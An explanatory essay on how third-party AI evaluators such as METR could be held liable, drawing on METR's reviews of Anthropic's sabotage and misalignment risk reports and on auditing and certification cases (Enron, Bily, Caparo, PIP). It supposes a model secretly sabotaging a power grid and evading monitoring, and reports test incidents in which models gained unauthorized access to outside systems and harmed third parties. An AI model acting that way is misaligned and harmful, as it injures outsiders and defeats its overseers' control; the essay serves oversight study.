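METR had seen much more a year earlier, when its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also drew on written answers from Anthropic and interviews with staff. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic argument about automated research and found, among other problems, that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, but other evidence persuaded it that the conclusion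 was right. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November, after Anthropic had widened METR's access.

| Published | Subject | What METR used | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Drafts, internal material, written answers, interviews | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models | The risk report, some non-public material, METR's own tests | Agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
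| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment | The internal risk report only | Best guess that the risk was low, mainly because of limited abilities |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated research | The internal risk report and extensive non-public data | Agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

METR agreed with Anthropic in all four reviews, but reporting only that would leave out most of what an injured person's lawyer would want to know.

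### Which statements an incident could contradict

Suppose that early in 2027 a copy of Mythos 5, working inside a utility company, secretly sabotages the power grid and people die. The victims' lawyers would compare the sabotage with what METR wrote.

METR's main reason for agreeing, that the models' abilities were limited, is the statement most open to challenge. If the sabotage took skills that METR had thought Mythos 5 lacked, METR was wrong about something important. To prove negligence, the lawyers would still have to show that a careful reader of the internal report would have noticed the mistake. They could point out that Anthropic listed, as the first limitation of its argument, that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed. METR could answer that it had only Anthropic's account of those capabilities, and that Anthropic was to blame for anything the account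 left out.

That answer would be weaker if METR had learned more from its other work. METR (2026) had used its own measurements of several Claude models in a review that March. In August Anthropic was also assembling transcripts for METR from hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. Even if the three reviewers relied on one document, a court might ask whether they knew of anything from their colleagues' work that contradicted it.

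METR's caveats would protect it better on other points. If the model had evaded Anthropic's monitoring, METR could show that it had warned about the monitoring. If Anthropic had retrained the model since July, METR's conclusion, which carries a date, would no longer cover it. And the words "best guess" make it hard to argue that METR had guaranteed anything. But neither these caveats nor the review's light, narrow scope would excuse METR for overlooking a clear warning in the only document it read.

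METR commits itself most firmly on its own conduct, where it knows whether its statements are true. It wrote that Anthropic made no redactions to the review and that METR changed none of its conclusions while the company checked the text. If the drafts showed that METR had removed a serious warning at Anthropic's request, the case would look less like negligence and more like wilful misconduct.

METR's opinion concerns catastrophes, so many incidents would not test it. Mythos 5 had already harmed outsiders on a smaller scale, during a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute. Even a catastrophe would not prove whether the risk had been low or high, since unlikely things happen. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that companies across the field do not make standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. A reviewer who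 agrees with a vague claim is hard to prove wrong. METR could make its opinions easier to judge by giving a probability and naming in advance the kinds of incident that would change its mind.

### Contract terms, public and private

The published terms mostly concern confidentiality. For the October review, Anthropic could redact any passage or veto publication. It did neither, and METR made only small changes, mostly to wording, after the company commented. But if a developer privately vetoes a critical review, the public sees only the favourable ones and may think the evaluator is more lenient than it is.

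Anthropic changed its terms that month. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish the results of its risk assessments. METR's November reviews describe Anthropic's right to redact non-public information, but no veto. METR may disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it.

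Wider access did not make the evidence easier for outsiders to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. After an incident, METR would find it harder to say Anthropic had hidden the problem, but only an investigator with the unredacted files could tell whether METR had interpreted the evidence reasonably.

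Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR takes no money from frontier developers, but six of its employees work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Adan and colleagues count an evaluator's resources as fully under its control only if the provider cannot withdraw them at will. Anthropic also works with the consulting firm Accenture, and neither company has disclosed the fee.

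Disclaimers are common and easy to find. METR put its note on scope and access at the top of the October review, and the UK institute states that its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety. Developers can also make statements that protect the evaluator. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI completed during the evaluation of GPT-5. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. If an incident later proved one of those answers false, METR would have a written record that OpenAI had misinformed it.

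The clauses on liability are not public, so outsiders cannot tell who would pay if the evaluator missed a problem. Commercial contracts often cap how much one party can recover from the other, commonly at the amount of the fee. An evaluator that charged $450,000, about the middle of the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a limited audit, would then owe a developer at most about 1% of a $40 million loss. If the evaluator charged nothing, that cap would be zero, so the contract would have to set a specific sum for the developer to have any remedy. Neither kind of cap would bind the hospital group in the earlier example, because it never signed the contract.

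An indemnity could matter more to people outside the contract, because it is a promise to cover another party's losses, including damages that a third party wins in court. If a developer indemnified its evaluator, the hospital group would have a better chance of collecting its $40 million, and a small nonprofit could test dangerous models without risking bankruptcy. But the evaluator would have less financial reason to be careful, and its survival could depend on the company it was judging. The contract could reduce the first problem by excluding wilful misconduct and serious carelessness. An indemnity from a nonprofit to a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars would be worth little.

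These clauses are already relevant because tests themselves have caused harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a challenge in which the UK institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. An evaluation partner that Anthropic does not name built all four tests. Claude was not supposed to have internet access, but a misconfiguration allowed it. The owners of the outside systems had not agreed to any of this. A claim by one of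 them would be simpler than a claim over a missed danger, because the test itself caused the damage.

### Corrections and lawsuits after incidents

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, the most prominent case so far, names no evaluator. Evaluators have corrected their work in public, though usually for reasons other than a failed prediction. The UK institute reported the Mythos 5 incident itself on 4 August. It corrected its methods rather than a verdict about the model, and no longer leaves internet access on by default in such tests.

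METR's practice in May was more useful for assigning fault. Anthropic planned to revise its risk report after METR's criticism, so METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and recommended that people read the original review. Anyone investigating a later incident could see what METR thought of the evidence before Anthropic improved it.

METR's review also helped expose a mistake in Anthropic's own search. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents. While gathering transcripts for METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Preparing records for an outside reviewer can make a developer check them more thoroughly, whatever the reviewer concludes.

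None of these corrections withdrew a favourable opinion because a later event had contradicted it. An incident may eventually seem to contradict METR's October review, but the review is qualified enough that METR could explain the incident without changing its opinion.

### Who would notice a miss

The developer usually has the best chance of noticing that an evaluator missed something, because it holds the logs. But it may have good reasons to keep quiet, and customers and journalists normally depend on it to disclose an incident. The developer can also miss things. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August.

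*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and classifies 68% as internal. The same outside evaluators assess models from multiple developers, and some receive funding from developers they help to evaluate. With so few outside evaluators and so few published results, customers have little basis for comparing the evaluators' records.

Reputation would be slow to distinguish careful evaluators from careless ones even if everyone heard about every incident. Suppose a careful evaluator clears only models with a 1% chance of causing a serious incident within a year, and a careless one clears models with a 10% chance. A model cleared by the careful evaluator is then 1.1 times as likely (0.99 ÷ 0.90) to go a year without an incident. Someone who initially thought an evaluator equally likely to be careful or careless would need to see about 24 such results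 in a row to think it ten times as likely to be careful. A single incident would shift the odds tenfold toward careless, provided that people could connect it to the evaluator. METR publishes only a few of these reviews a year, and developers replace their models within months.

A developer, by contrast, knows immediately if it dislikes a report. It can decline to renew the evaluator's access, and few other developers have frontier models to evaluate. Adan and colleagues describe research showing that this pressure can influence an evaluator even if nobody censors it. So an evaluator may fear writing a harsh report, which could end its access within weeks, more than missing a danger, which might never be discovered. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, lost its clients within months of its failure becoming public, but that failure was far easier to see than a danger missed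 in an AI evaluation.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small to restrain it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared evaluators working inside AI companies with bank supervisors. Gyges replies that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that such relationships could disqualify an accountant from auditing a company.

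The criticism of METR's authority is hard to answer, but the record does not suggest that METR simply avoids offending Anthropic. In May it told the public that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and by October the company had given it more access. METR then criticized the misalignment report while Anthropic still had a veto. But METR acknowledged in its Hugging Face investigation that concern about future invitations had affected some of its drafting, and outsiders cannot detect warnings that an evaluator never writes down. Changing who pays the evaluator, as regulators did with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, would not be enough, because METR already takes no money from the developers and still needs their permission.

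### Whether developers act on warnings

Even an evaluator that states its findings plainly may have little effect on what AI companies do. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence that companies respond to outside findings. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations, published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. They classed 211 of these as adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, judged by the developers' own safety frameworks.

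Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For each of these, the team looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company documented it publicly and attributed it to the finding. The team found no such response in 154 cases, or 86%. It also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, with binding action in only one case.

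The 86% may include warnings that companies acted on, because a developer may fix a problem quietly or credit the fix to its own staff, and the confidentiality terms in evaluation contracts make silence easier. The study also counted responses that didn't work as responses. The result still matters for assigning blame, because after an incident an outsider often cannot tell whether the developer ignored the evaluator's warning or tried to fix the problem and failed, and the evaluator's contract may prevent it from saying.

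A dated public reply to each serious finding would settle many of these disputes. The Belfer team recommends formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, based partly on oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. Most of these procedures would give developers new duties, but they would also expose evaluators to more scrutiny, because a company that must answer a finding in public has a strong reason to check whether it is right.

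### Legal protection and accountability

Researchers who probe AI models without permission can lose their accounts or receive legal threats. Adan and colleagues note that this has prompted calls for a safe harbour for evaluators. It would protect them from action by the developer, such as a claim that they broke its terms of use by trying to make a model misbehave. A safe harbour fits well with accountability, because people can judge an evaluator's work only if the evaluator dares to publish it. It would become more important under the Belfer proposals, since a false alarm would do a developer more harm if the company had to act on it.

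The conflict begins when a safe harbour also blocks claims by people the incident harmed. Its supporters usually want to protect good-faith work, but an evaluator can be honest and still negligent if it doesn't take enough care. For example, it might read a risk report too quickly, miss a clear warning and sincerely declare the risk low. A law that protects everyone who meant well would leave the victims with no claim against that evaluator.

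Brundage and colleagues try to avoid this by also requiring established best practice. But Cotra finds no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A court could refuse the protection because no accepted practice exists, so the safe harbour would reassure nobody. Or it could accept whatever evaluators commonly do, and a few weeks of black-box testing would become a legal defence just because it was common.

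A narrower rule might address more of both sides' concerns. Lawmakers could protect evaluators from developers' claims over any honest finding, including a false alarm. Victims could still sue over careless work, up to a sum that the evaluator can insure. To qualify for the protection, an evaluator could be required to keep a complete file of the test transcripts, the drafts and the developer's comments. METR's October review would probably do well under such a rule because METR disclosed how little it had seen, while a confident report based on the same single document would not.

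## Arthur Andersen and the question of whom an auditor answers to

Courts have been working out for about a century what company auditors owe to people who never hired them, and a judge hearing a first claim against an AI evaluator would probably start with those cases. In both jobs, the client chooses the assessor and supplies most of the information, and outsiders who had no say in the arrangement act on the result. The most famous auditing failure is Arthur Andersen's audit of Enron, an American energy company that filed for bankruptcy in December 2001.

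### What Andersen approved at Enron

Andersen gave clean opinions on Enron's accounts for 1997 to 2000, meaning it considered them fair and had no reservations. In November 2001 Enron announced that the accounts for all four years were wrong. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), written by a special committee of Enron's board, gives the size of the corrections.

| Year | Net income first reported | Reduction | Increase in reported debt |
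|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $105 million | $28 million | $711 million |
| 1998 | $703 million | $133 million | $561 million |
| 1999 | $893 million | $248 million | $685 million |
| 2000 | $979 million | $99 million | $628 million |

The errors involved special purpose entities, which are separate businesses a company uses for particular deals. Enron could leave such an entity's debts off its own balance sheet if an independent owner controlled the entity and had invested at least 3% of the entity's assets, with that money at risk throughout. An entity called Chewco failed this test because it had borrowed almost all its money. The committee could not tell whether Enron or Andersen had been careless or whether somebody had put their own interests first. Andersen declined to discuss the matter with the committee.

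Andersen's responsibility is clearer for other deals. Its chief executive told Congress that the firm was wrong in 1999 to accept a second entity as independent. Andersen also helped to structure the Raptors, a group of entities that promised to cover Enron's losses on its investments. Enron had funded them mainly with its own shares, so it was in effect insuring itself. When the investments and Enron's share price fell together, two of the Raptors could not pay. By then the group had supplied more than 80% of Enron's reported pre-tax earnings for the second half of 2000.

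The most damaging evidence against Andersen is an internal e-mail from February 2001, which suggests that the firm had concerns about how Enron was disclosing its deals with partnerships run by its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. A week later, Andersen's lead partner told the board's audit committee that the firm had reviewed the required disclosures and would issue a clean opinion. If Andersen did have those concerns, it found a problem and did not tell the committee, which is much harder to excuse than missing it.

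Andersen also audited deals it had been paid to advise on. Enron paid it $5.7 million, in addition to its audit fees, for work on the Chewco and Fastow partnerships, and the Congressional Research Service (2002) asked whether consulting had compromised the firm's independence. An AI evaluator that helped a developer design its safeguards and then assessed them would have the same conflict of interest.

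Andersen rejected the committee's findings as a "self-review" that shifted blame away from Enron's leaders, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). The criticism had some merit, since one of the three committee members had sat on Enron's board during the deals, although he took no part in judging the board's conduct. The committee also saw only some of Andersen's working papers and took its accounting advice from Deloitte, a competitor of Andersen's. But Andersen's admission about 1999 does not depend on the committee's impartiality.

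### How the firm collapsed

Prosecutors charged Andersen over its handling of documents, not over the audits. The firm's policy was to keep the key documents behind an audit and discard notes, drafts and memos. In the weeks before Enron's bankruptcy, an in-house lawyer suggested reminding the Enron team of this policy, and the lead partner did so, as ABA Journal's *Of Motives and Memos* recounts. Staff shredded files and deleted e-mails. Andersen maintained that the lawyer's advice was lawful, but the firm knew a federal investigation was imminent, according to SCOTUSblog's *Decision in Arthur Andersen v. United States*.

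The government charged Andersen with obstruction of justice in March 2002, and a jury convicted it in June. Clients left after the indictment, and the firm shrank from 28,000 employees in the United States to a small staff, according to Greenhouse in *Justices Reject Auditor Verdict in Enron Scandal*. In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge had not required the jury to find that Andersen knew its actions were wrong. The ruling came too late to save the firm, and it did not settle whether Andersen had known.

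Andersen therefore collapsed because its clients left, well before the courts had finished deciding whether it had committed a crime. They left because of the indictment as well as the damage to Andersen's reputation. Greenhouse dates the loss of clients to the indictment, and a listed company has good reason to leave an auditor that may soon lose its right to practise. An AI evaluator that faces no criminal charge and has no licence to lose might survive a comparable mistake.

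The collapse punished thousands of employees who had never worked on Enron's accounts. It did little for investors who had relied on the audits, since a firm without clients has less money to pay damages. It also left only four large firms dominating American auditing. There had been eight in the early 1980s, and mergers had reduced them to five before Enron failed.

With only four large audit firms left, prosecutors could less credibly threaten to destroy another. KPMG, one of the four, admitted in 2005 that it had helped wealthy clients evade taxes. Prosecutors agreed to defer prosecution in return for $456 million and changes at the firm. A conviction might have left the largest companies with three auditors to choose from, and conflicts of interest would have ruled out some of those. AI evaluation has even less spare capacity. If one of the few groups that can test for biological risk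 or deceptive behaviour missed a danger, developers and regulators might keep using that group because they had no replacement.

### Who can sue over a careless report

Most people who lose money after a bad audit never hired the auditor. The leading American case on their rights is the New York Court of Appeals' *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931). A rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co., hired accountants to certify its balance sheet. The accountants knew Stern would show it to lenders and supplied 32 numbered copies. The balance sheet put Stern's net worth at just over $1 million, but the company was insolvent. An employee had added about $707,000 of fictitious sales to the ledger, and the 17 invoices behind them looked suspicious at a glance. A lender the accountants had never been told about relied on a copy, lost its money and won $187,576 from a jury.

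The court agreed that a jury could find the audit careless, but it threw out the negligence verdict. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo worried that a single blunder could expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". In an earlier case, a buyer of beans could sue the public weighers who gave him an inaccurate certificate, because the purpose of the weighing was to inform him. Cardozo distinguished that case on the ground that Stern's audit was mainly for Stern itself.

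The lender could still sue for fraud, and the court sent that claim back for a new trial. The accountants had certified as a fact that the balance sheet matched the books, and a jury might find that they had never checked. Claiming to know something without knowing it can be fraud, even if the speaker believes it. The accountants said they had sampled about 200 invoices. Cardozo thought that sampling was probably adequate for regular entries, but not for a large item that an employee had added after the accountants had totalled the ledger. An AI evaluator would face a similar argument if it reported a test it had never run.

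Many American courts have since adopted a somewhat wider rule from section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute. Under this rule, someone who carelessly supplies false information to guide others in business is liable for financial losses to a limited group of people whom they intend to guide, or know that their client intends to guide. The losses must come from relying on the information in the kind of transaction the supplier had in mind.

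The California Supreme Court's *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992) gives examples of when outsiders can sue an auditor. If a client tells its auditor that it needs the audit to obtain a $50,000 loan, the eventual lender can sue even if nobody named it in advance. If the auditor agreed that only one particular bank would see the report, other lenders cannot sue. An auditor that produces an ordinary annual report for no stated purpose generally owes nothing to outsiders, even though it knows that lenders often read such reports. The rule exists because an auditor that knows about a transaction can estimate the risk, then charge more, do more work or turn the job down.

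English judges reached a similar result by asking what the audit was for. In *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), Caparo had bought shares in Fidelity, an electrical equipment company, and then taken it over. Caparo said that Fidelity's audited profit of £1.3 million should have been a loss of more than £400,000. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care, either as an outside investor or as a shareholder buying more shares. The law required an audit so that shareholders could exercise their rights together at the general meeting, not to help anyone choose investments. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's customer might have no claim against an evaluator if the law required the evaluation only to help a regulator supervise developers.

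Lord Bridge, who gave the leading opinion, said that a duty of care requires foreseeable harm, a close enough relationship and a situation in which imposing the duty is fair, just and reasonable. He admitted that the last two were little more than labels, and preferred to reason by analogy with decided cases. When a careless statement caused financial loss, he expected the claimant to show that the defendant knew the statement would reach them, or an identifiable group that included them, in connection with a particular kind of transaction. The defendant must also have known that the claimant would very likely rely on the statement.

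A disclaimer can defeat such a claim, but not always. The House of Lords discussed an earlier case in which a disclaimer had protected bankers who gave a customer a favourable credit reference. In another case, surveyors carelessly valued houses for mortgage lenders, knowing that the buyers would probably rely on the valuations, and the judges struck down the surveyors' disclaimers under a statute on unfair contract terms. An evaluator in England that knows a particular customer is relying on its report should not assume that a disclaimer will protect it.

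*Bily* may matter most for AI because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California. Arthur Young gave a clean opinion on Osborne Computer's 1982 accounts, which reported a profit of $69,000. The investors' expert estimated that the company had actually lost more than $3 million. A senior auditor had found $1.3 million in unrecorded liabilities and recommended telling the board about weaknesses in the company's controls, but his superiors did not do so. Osborne went bankrupt within months, and a jury awarded its investors about $4.3 million for negligence.

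The California Supreme Court reversed the award by five votes to two. It held that only the client can sue an auditor for general negligence. People whom the auditor specifically intended to guide can sue for negligent misrepresentation, which means making a false statement without reasonable grounds for believing it. Anyone whom the auditor could reasonably have expected to rely on the report can sue for intentional fraud.

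The majority thought a wider duty would make auditors pay far more than their fault deserved, because the client controls the records and, after a bankruptcy, the auditor is often the only solvent party left to sue. It thought investors and lenders could protect themselves by commissioning their own audit or demanding better terms. The judges also doubted that more lawsuits would produce better audits, and expected auditors to avoid young industries where many companies fail. New Jersey's highest court had taken the opposite view in 1983, arguing that liability would encourage more thorough work and that auditors could insure against it. The California judges noted that they had seen no data showing that liability improves audits, but their own prediction was also largely theoretical.

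### Physical injury and the exploding fire extinguisher

All these cases concerned lost money. Courts treat physical injury differently, partly because an accident usually harms a limited number of people, while any number of investors can rely on the same report. Section 324A of the Restatement covers someone who provides a service to a client and should recognize that the service is necessary to protect a third party. A provider who is careless can be liable for physical harm to the third party or their property. The claimant must show that the carelessness increased the risk, that the provider had taken over a duty the client owed the third party, or that the harm resulted from the client's or the third party's reliance on the service.

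The federal district court in Delaware applied the rule to product testing in *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967). Allen Hempstead was helping to put out a fire at the Virginia apartment complex where he worked when a colleague's fire extinguisher exploded and injured him. The extinguisher carried a label from Underwriters' Laboratories, a nonprofit that tested products and listed those that met its standards. Hempstead sued the manufacturer and the laboratory, though he had no contract with the laboratory.

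The laboratory argued that it did not approve designs, and that the manufacturer had caused the explosion by joining the metal parts badly. The judge replied that listing a product implied approval of its design. The county's fire code let officials rely on such listings when deciding which extinguishers were suitable, so the listing had helped the manufacturer sell the extinguisher. He found no earlier decision on a testing company's liability and concluded that Virginia's courts would probably apply section 324A.

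The judge ruled only that the case should go to trial, not that the laboratory was liable. He assumed for the sake of argument that the laboratory had been careless, and he was predicting the law of another state. He also read section 324A generously, comparing the risk after a careless approval with the risk if the laboratory had taken reasonable care. Some later courts have asked instead whether the service left people in more danger than if nobody had provided it. An evaluator would often win under that test, because a developer might have released the same model without any evaluation.

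### Three claimants after an AI incident

Suppose the evaluator from the earlier hospital example tested the model carelessly and published its report, and criminals then used the model to attack several organizations. The developer has to withdraw the model. A payroll company that had read the report before building the model into its software loses $5 million. A hospital patient is injured because the hospital's computers are down.

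The developer can most easily prove that the evaluator owed it a duty. Under *Bily*, a client can sue over how the auditor conducted the whole assessment, without having to identify a false statement in the report. The California Supreme Court defined the client as whoever contracts for or engages the auditor's services, so an evaluator that charges nothing might still owe this duty. A liability cap in the contract could limit what the developer recovers.

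The payroll company would probably lose. A report that anyone can download resembles an ordinary annual audit, which generally creates no duty to outsiders. The company would have a better case if the developer had told the evaluator that the report was meant to persuade payroll companies to buy the model. It would also need to show that the report contained a false or unjustified statement. An evaluator that accurately described three weeks of limited testing may have done poor work without saying anything untrue.

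The company's lawyers could argue that one of the main reasons for *Bily* does not fit AI, because a payroll company cannot make a developer switch off a model's safeguards for the company's own testers, whereas an investor can commission a second audit. The company could still ask the developer for a warranty, though a small customer has little bargaining power. The rest of the court's reasoning fits evaluators well, since they, like auditors, depend on the client for information and might turn down the riskiest work.

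The patient has probably never heard of the evaluator, but of the people outside the contract, the patient may have the best argument that the evaluator owed them a duty. Section 324A does not require the victim to have read anything the evaluator wrote. A test for cyberattack or biological weapons risk has little purpose except to protect people like the patient, and the developer may have relied on the result when it released the model. The evaluator's disclaimer would not bind the patient as a contract term, but it could help show how much the evaluator had undertaken to do.

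The comparison with *Hempstead* is far from exact. Underwriters' Laboratories set a standard, decided whether products met it and let manufacturers use its name on a label. Most AI evaluators do none of this, and the patient would also have to show that the evaluator should be liable despite the criminals' role in causing the harm. The comparison would be much closer if governments licensed verifiers to certify models and officials relied on the certificates, as the county relied on the laboratory's listings. European courts have faced a similar question about the company that certified the manufacturer of the PIP breast implants.

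### Paying only a share of the loss

Even if an evaluator owes a duty, the law can limit how much the evaluator pays. Suppose a court finds a $40 million loss to be 60% the developer's fault, 30% the criminals' and 10% the evaluator's. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $40 million from any of them, and whoever pays can then try to recover the others' shares. Under proportionate liability, the evaluator owes only $4 million. The victim collects $24 million from the developer and, if nobody catches the criminals, does not recover the remaining $12 million.

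Proportionate liability addresses much of the concern in *Bily* that an auditor would have to pay for its client's failure. In 1995 Congress adopted a version for private claims under federal securities law. Defendants who knowingly broke the law remain liable for the whole loss, while others generally pay only their own share. A similar rule for AI evaluators would keep a strong penalty for falsified evaluations and make ordinary mistakes easier to insure.

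The rule might change less in practice than it did for auditors. Enron was bankrupt, which made Andersen an obvious target, but a leading AI developer has far more money than its evaluators, so most victims would sue the developer first. The rule would matter more if the developer were a failed start-up or had a good defence, because it would then protect the evaluator at the victim's expense.

### What public inspection added after 2002

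Before Enron, the large American audit firms reviewed one another. Deloitte reviewed Andersen in late 2001 and examined its Houston office at length, but Powers and colleagues note that the review did not cover Andersen's work for Enron. In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Firms must register with the board to audit companies listed in the United States. The board inspects firms every year if they have more than 100 such clients, and at least once every three years if they have fewer.

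The inspectors choose audits and examine the working papers, so they can find careless work before a client collapses. The board can require training, fine a firm, restrict its work, suspend individual auditors or revoke the firm's registration. The lesser penalties punish bad work without putting the firm out of business, so a threat to use them is more believable than a threat to destroy a firm, as happened to Andersen. The act also requires auditors to keep their working papers for at least seven years and bars them from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit.

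The board publishes its findings about deficient audits without naming the clients. It keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year. This encourages firms to fix problems but gives investors less information for comparing firms. Inspections can also fail if a firm knows in advance which audits will be inspected. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 after staff used leaked lists of planned inspections to improve their files and some employees cheated on training exams.

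A similar board for AI, which Brundage and colleagues recommend, could check whether an evaluator's transcripts support its published conclusion and whether a warning disappeared between the first and last drafts. It would need inspectors who understand the tests and authority to see information that developers now keep confidential. Auditors had detailed professional standards long before 2002, so the audit board's inspectors could measure auditors' work against them. Inspectors of AI evaluators would have to develop many of their standards as they went along.

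## The PIP breast implants and the certifier that was deceived

Andersen had helped to structure some of the Enron deals that it audited, but an assessor can also miss a problem because its client hides it. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, deceived its certifier, the German company TÜV Rheinland, for more than seven years. German courts have rejected the patients' claims against TÜV, while France's highest civil court has upheld a finding that TÜV was at fault for not noticing the deception.

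TÜV was PIP's notified body, a private organization that an EU state designates to assess whether regulated products comply with EU law. A manufacturer chooses and pays its notified body, much as an AI developer usually chooses its evaluator.

### What TÜV agreed to check

PIP asked TÜV to assess its quality system and examine its design dossier under the EU's 1993 directive on medical devices, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. The quality system covered PIP's procedures for designing, making and inspecting implants. TÜV approved it in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into class III, its highest risk category, TÜV also certified the design of PIP's silicone-gel implants in March 2004 and again in May 2009. These certificates let PIP put the CE mark on the implants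 and sell them across the EU.

TÜV Rheinland never tested the implants themselves. Its *PIP breast implants* (2023) says the rules required it only to certify the quality system. That description omits the design dossier, which listed Nusil medical silicone gel as the approved filling. But TÜV was still checking documents and procedures, not the contents of finished implants. A patient who saw the CE mark could easily have assumed that somebody had checked the gel.

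### How PIP hid the gel

From October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with an unapproved industrial-grade gel. Medical-grade gel cost about seven times as much, according to DW's *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland*. PIP told TÜV's auditors that it used only the declared gel, and gave them matching batch records and manufacturing instructions. Its staff deleted purchases of the unapproved gel from the computerized purchasing records. They hid the gel itself only when they knew an audit was coming.

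PIP did not falsify its records of Nusil purchases. The records showed that purchases fell sharply from 2002 and that there were none in 2004, when the company made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain Nusil gel.

The French medical safety agency inspected PIP on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found the substitution. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later, and TÜV suspended its certificates. Health authorities in France and several other countries advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, because they could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation. Claims Journal (2013) reported government estimates that more than 42,000 women in Britain, 30,000 in France, and tens of thousands in Brazil, Venezuela and Colombia had received PIP implants.

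A criminal court in Marseille convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, and four other managers in 2013. The court treated TÜV Rheinland as one of the victims of their fraud, and higher courts later confirmed this, as TÜV points out in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023).

The agency found in two days what TÜV's auditors had missed for years, but its inspectors may have had a warning sign that most of those auditors never had. TÜV told the French courts that about 0.04% of PIP's implants had ruptured between 2002 and 2007, which was average for the industry, and that the rate rose only in late 2009.

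### The Schmitt ruling and the split between courts

Several distributors and hundreds of patients sued TÜV in the commercial court in Toulon. In 2013 the court found TÜV liable and ordered it to pay the distributors and the women millions of euros in compensation. Whether PIP had systematically deceived TÜV did not matter to the court, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. In July 2015 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned the decision, which meant the women would have to pay back their damages, as Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported.

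By then Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, had taken her claim to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. That court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what the 1993 directive required of a notified body. It answered in February 2017 in its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017).

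The judges held that a notified body was allowed to make unannounced inspections, test devices and examine the manufacturer's business records, but had no general duty to do so.

If there was evidence that a device might not meet the directive's requirements, however, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. French judges have since read this as a duty to check the devices or the purchase records, or to visit without warning. The EU court left national courts to decide whether a notified body had received such evidence in a particular case.

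National courts also had to decide on damages. Palmer and Campbell (2017) explain in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that the EU court accepted that a notified body's role is to protect the people who use the devices, but did not decide whether those people could sue the body directly. National law governs that question, but it must not treat such claims worse than similar domestic ones or make them practically impossible to win.

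So patients with the same implants, certified by the same company, could win in one country and lose in another. Schmitt lost her case in June 2017. By November 2023 TÜV counted more than 240 German decisions in its favour, and courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain had also rejected claims. In *PIP Breast Implants, the EU's New Approach for Goods and Market Surveillance*, Van Leeuwen (2017) sees the PIP cases as evidence that it is hard to link the EU's rules for putting products on the market to liability for defective ones.

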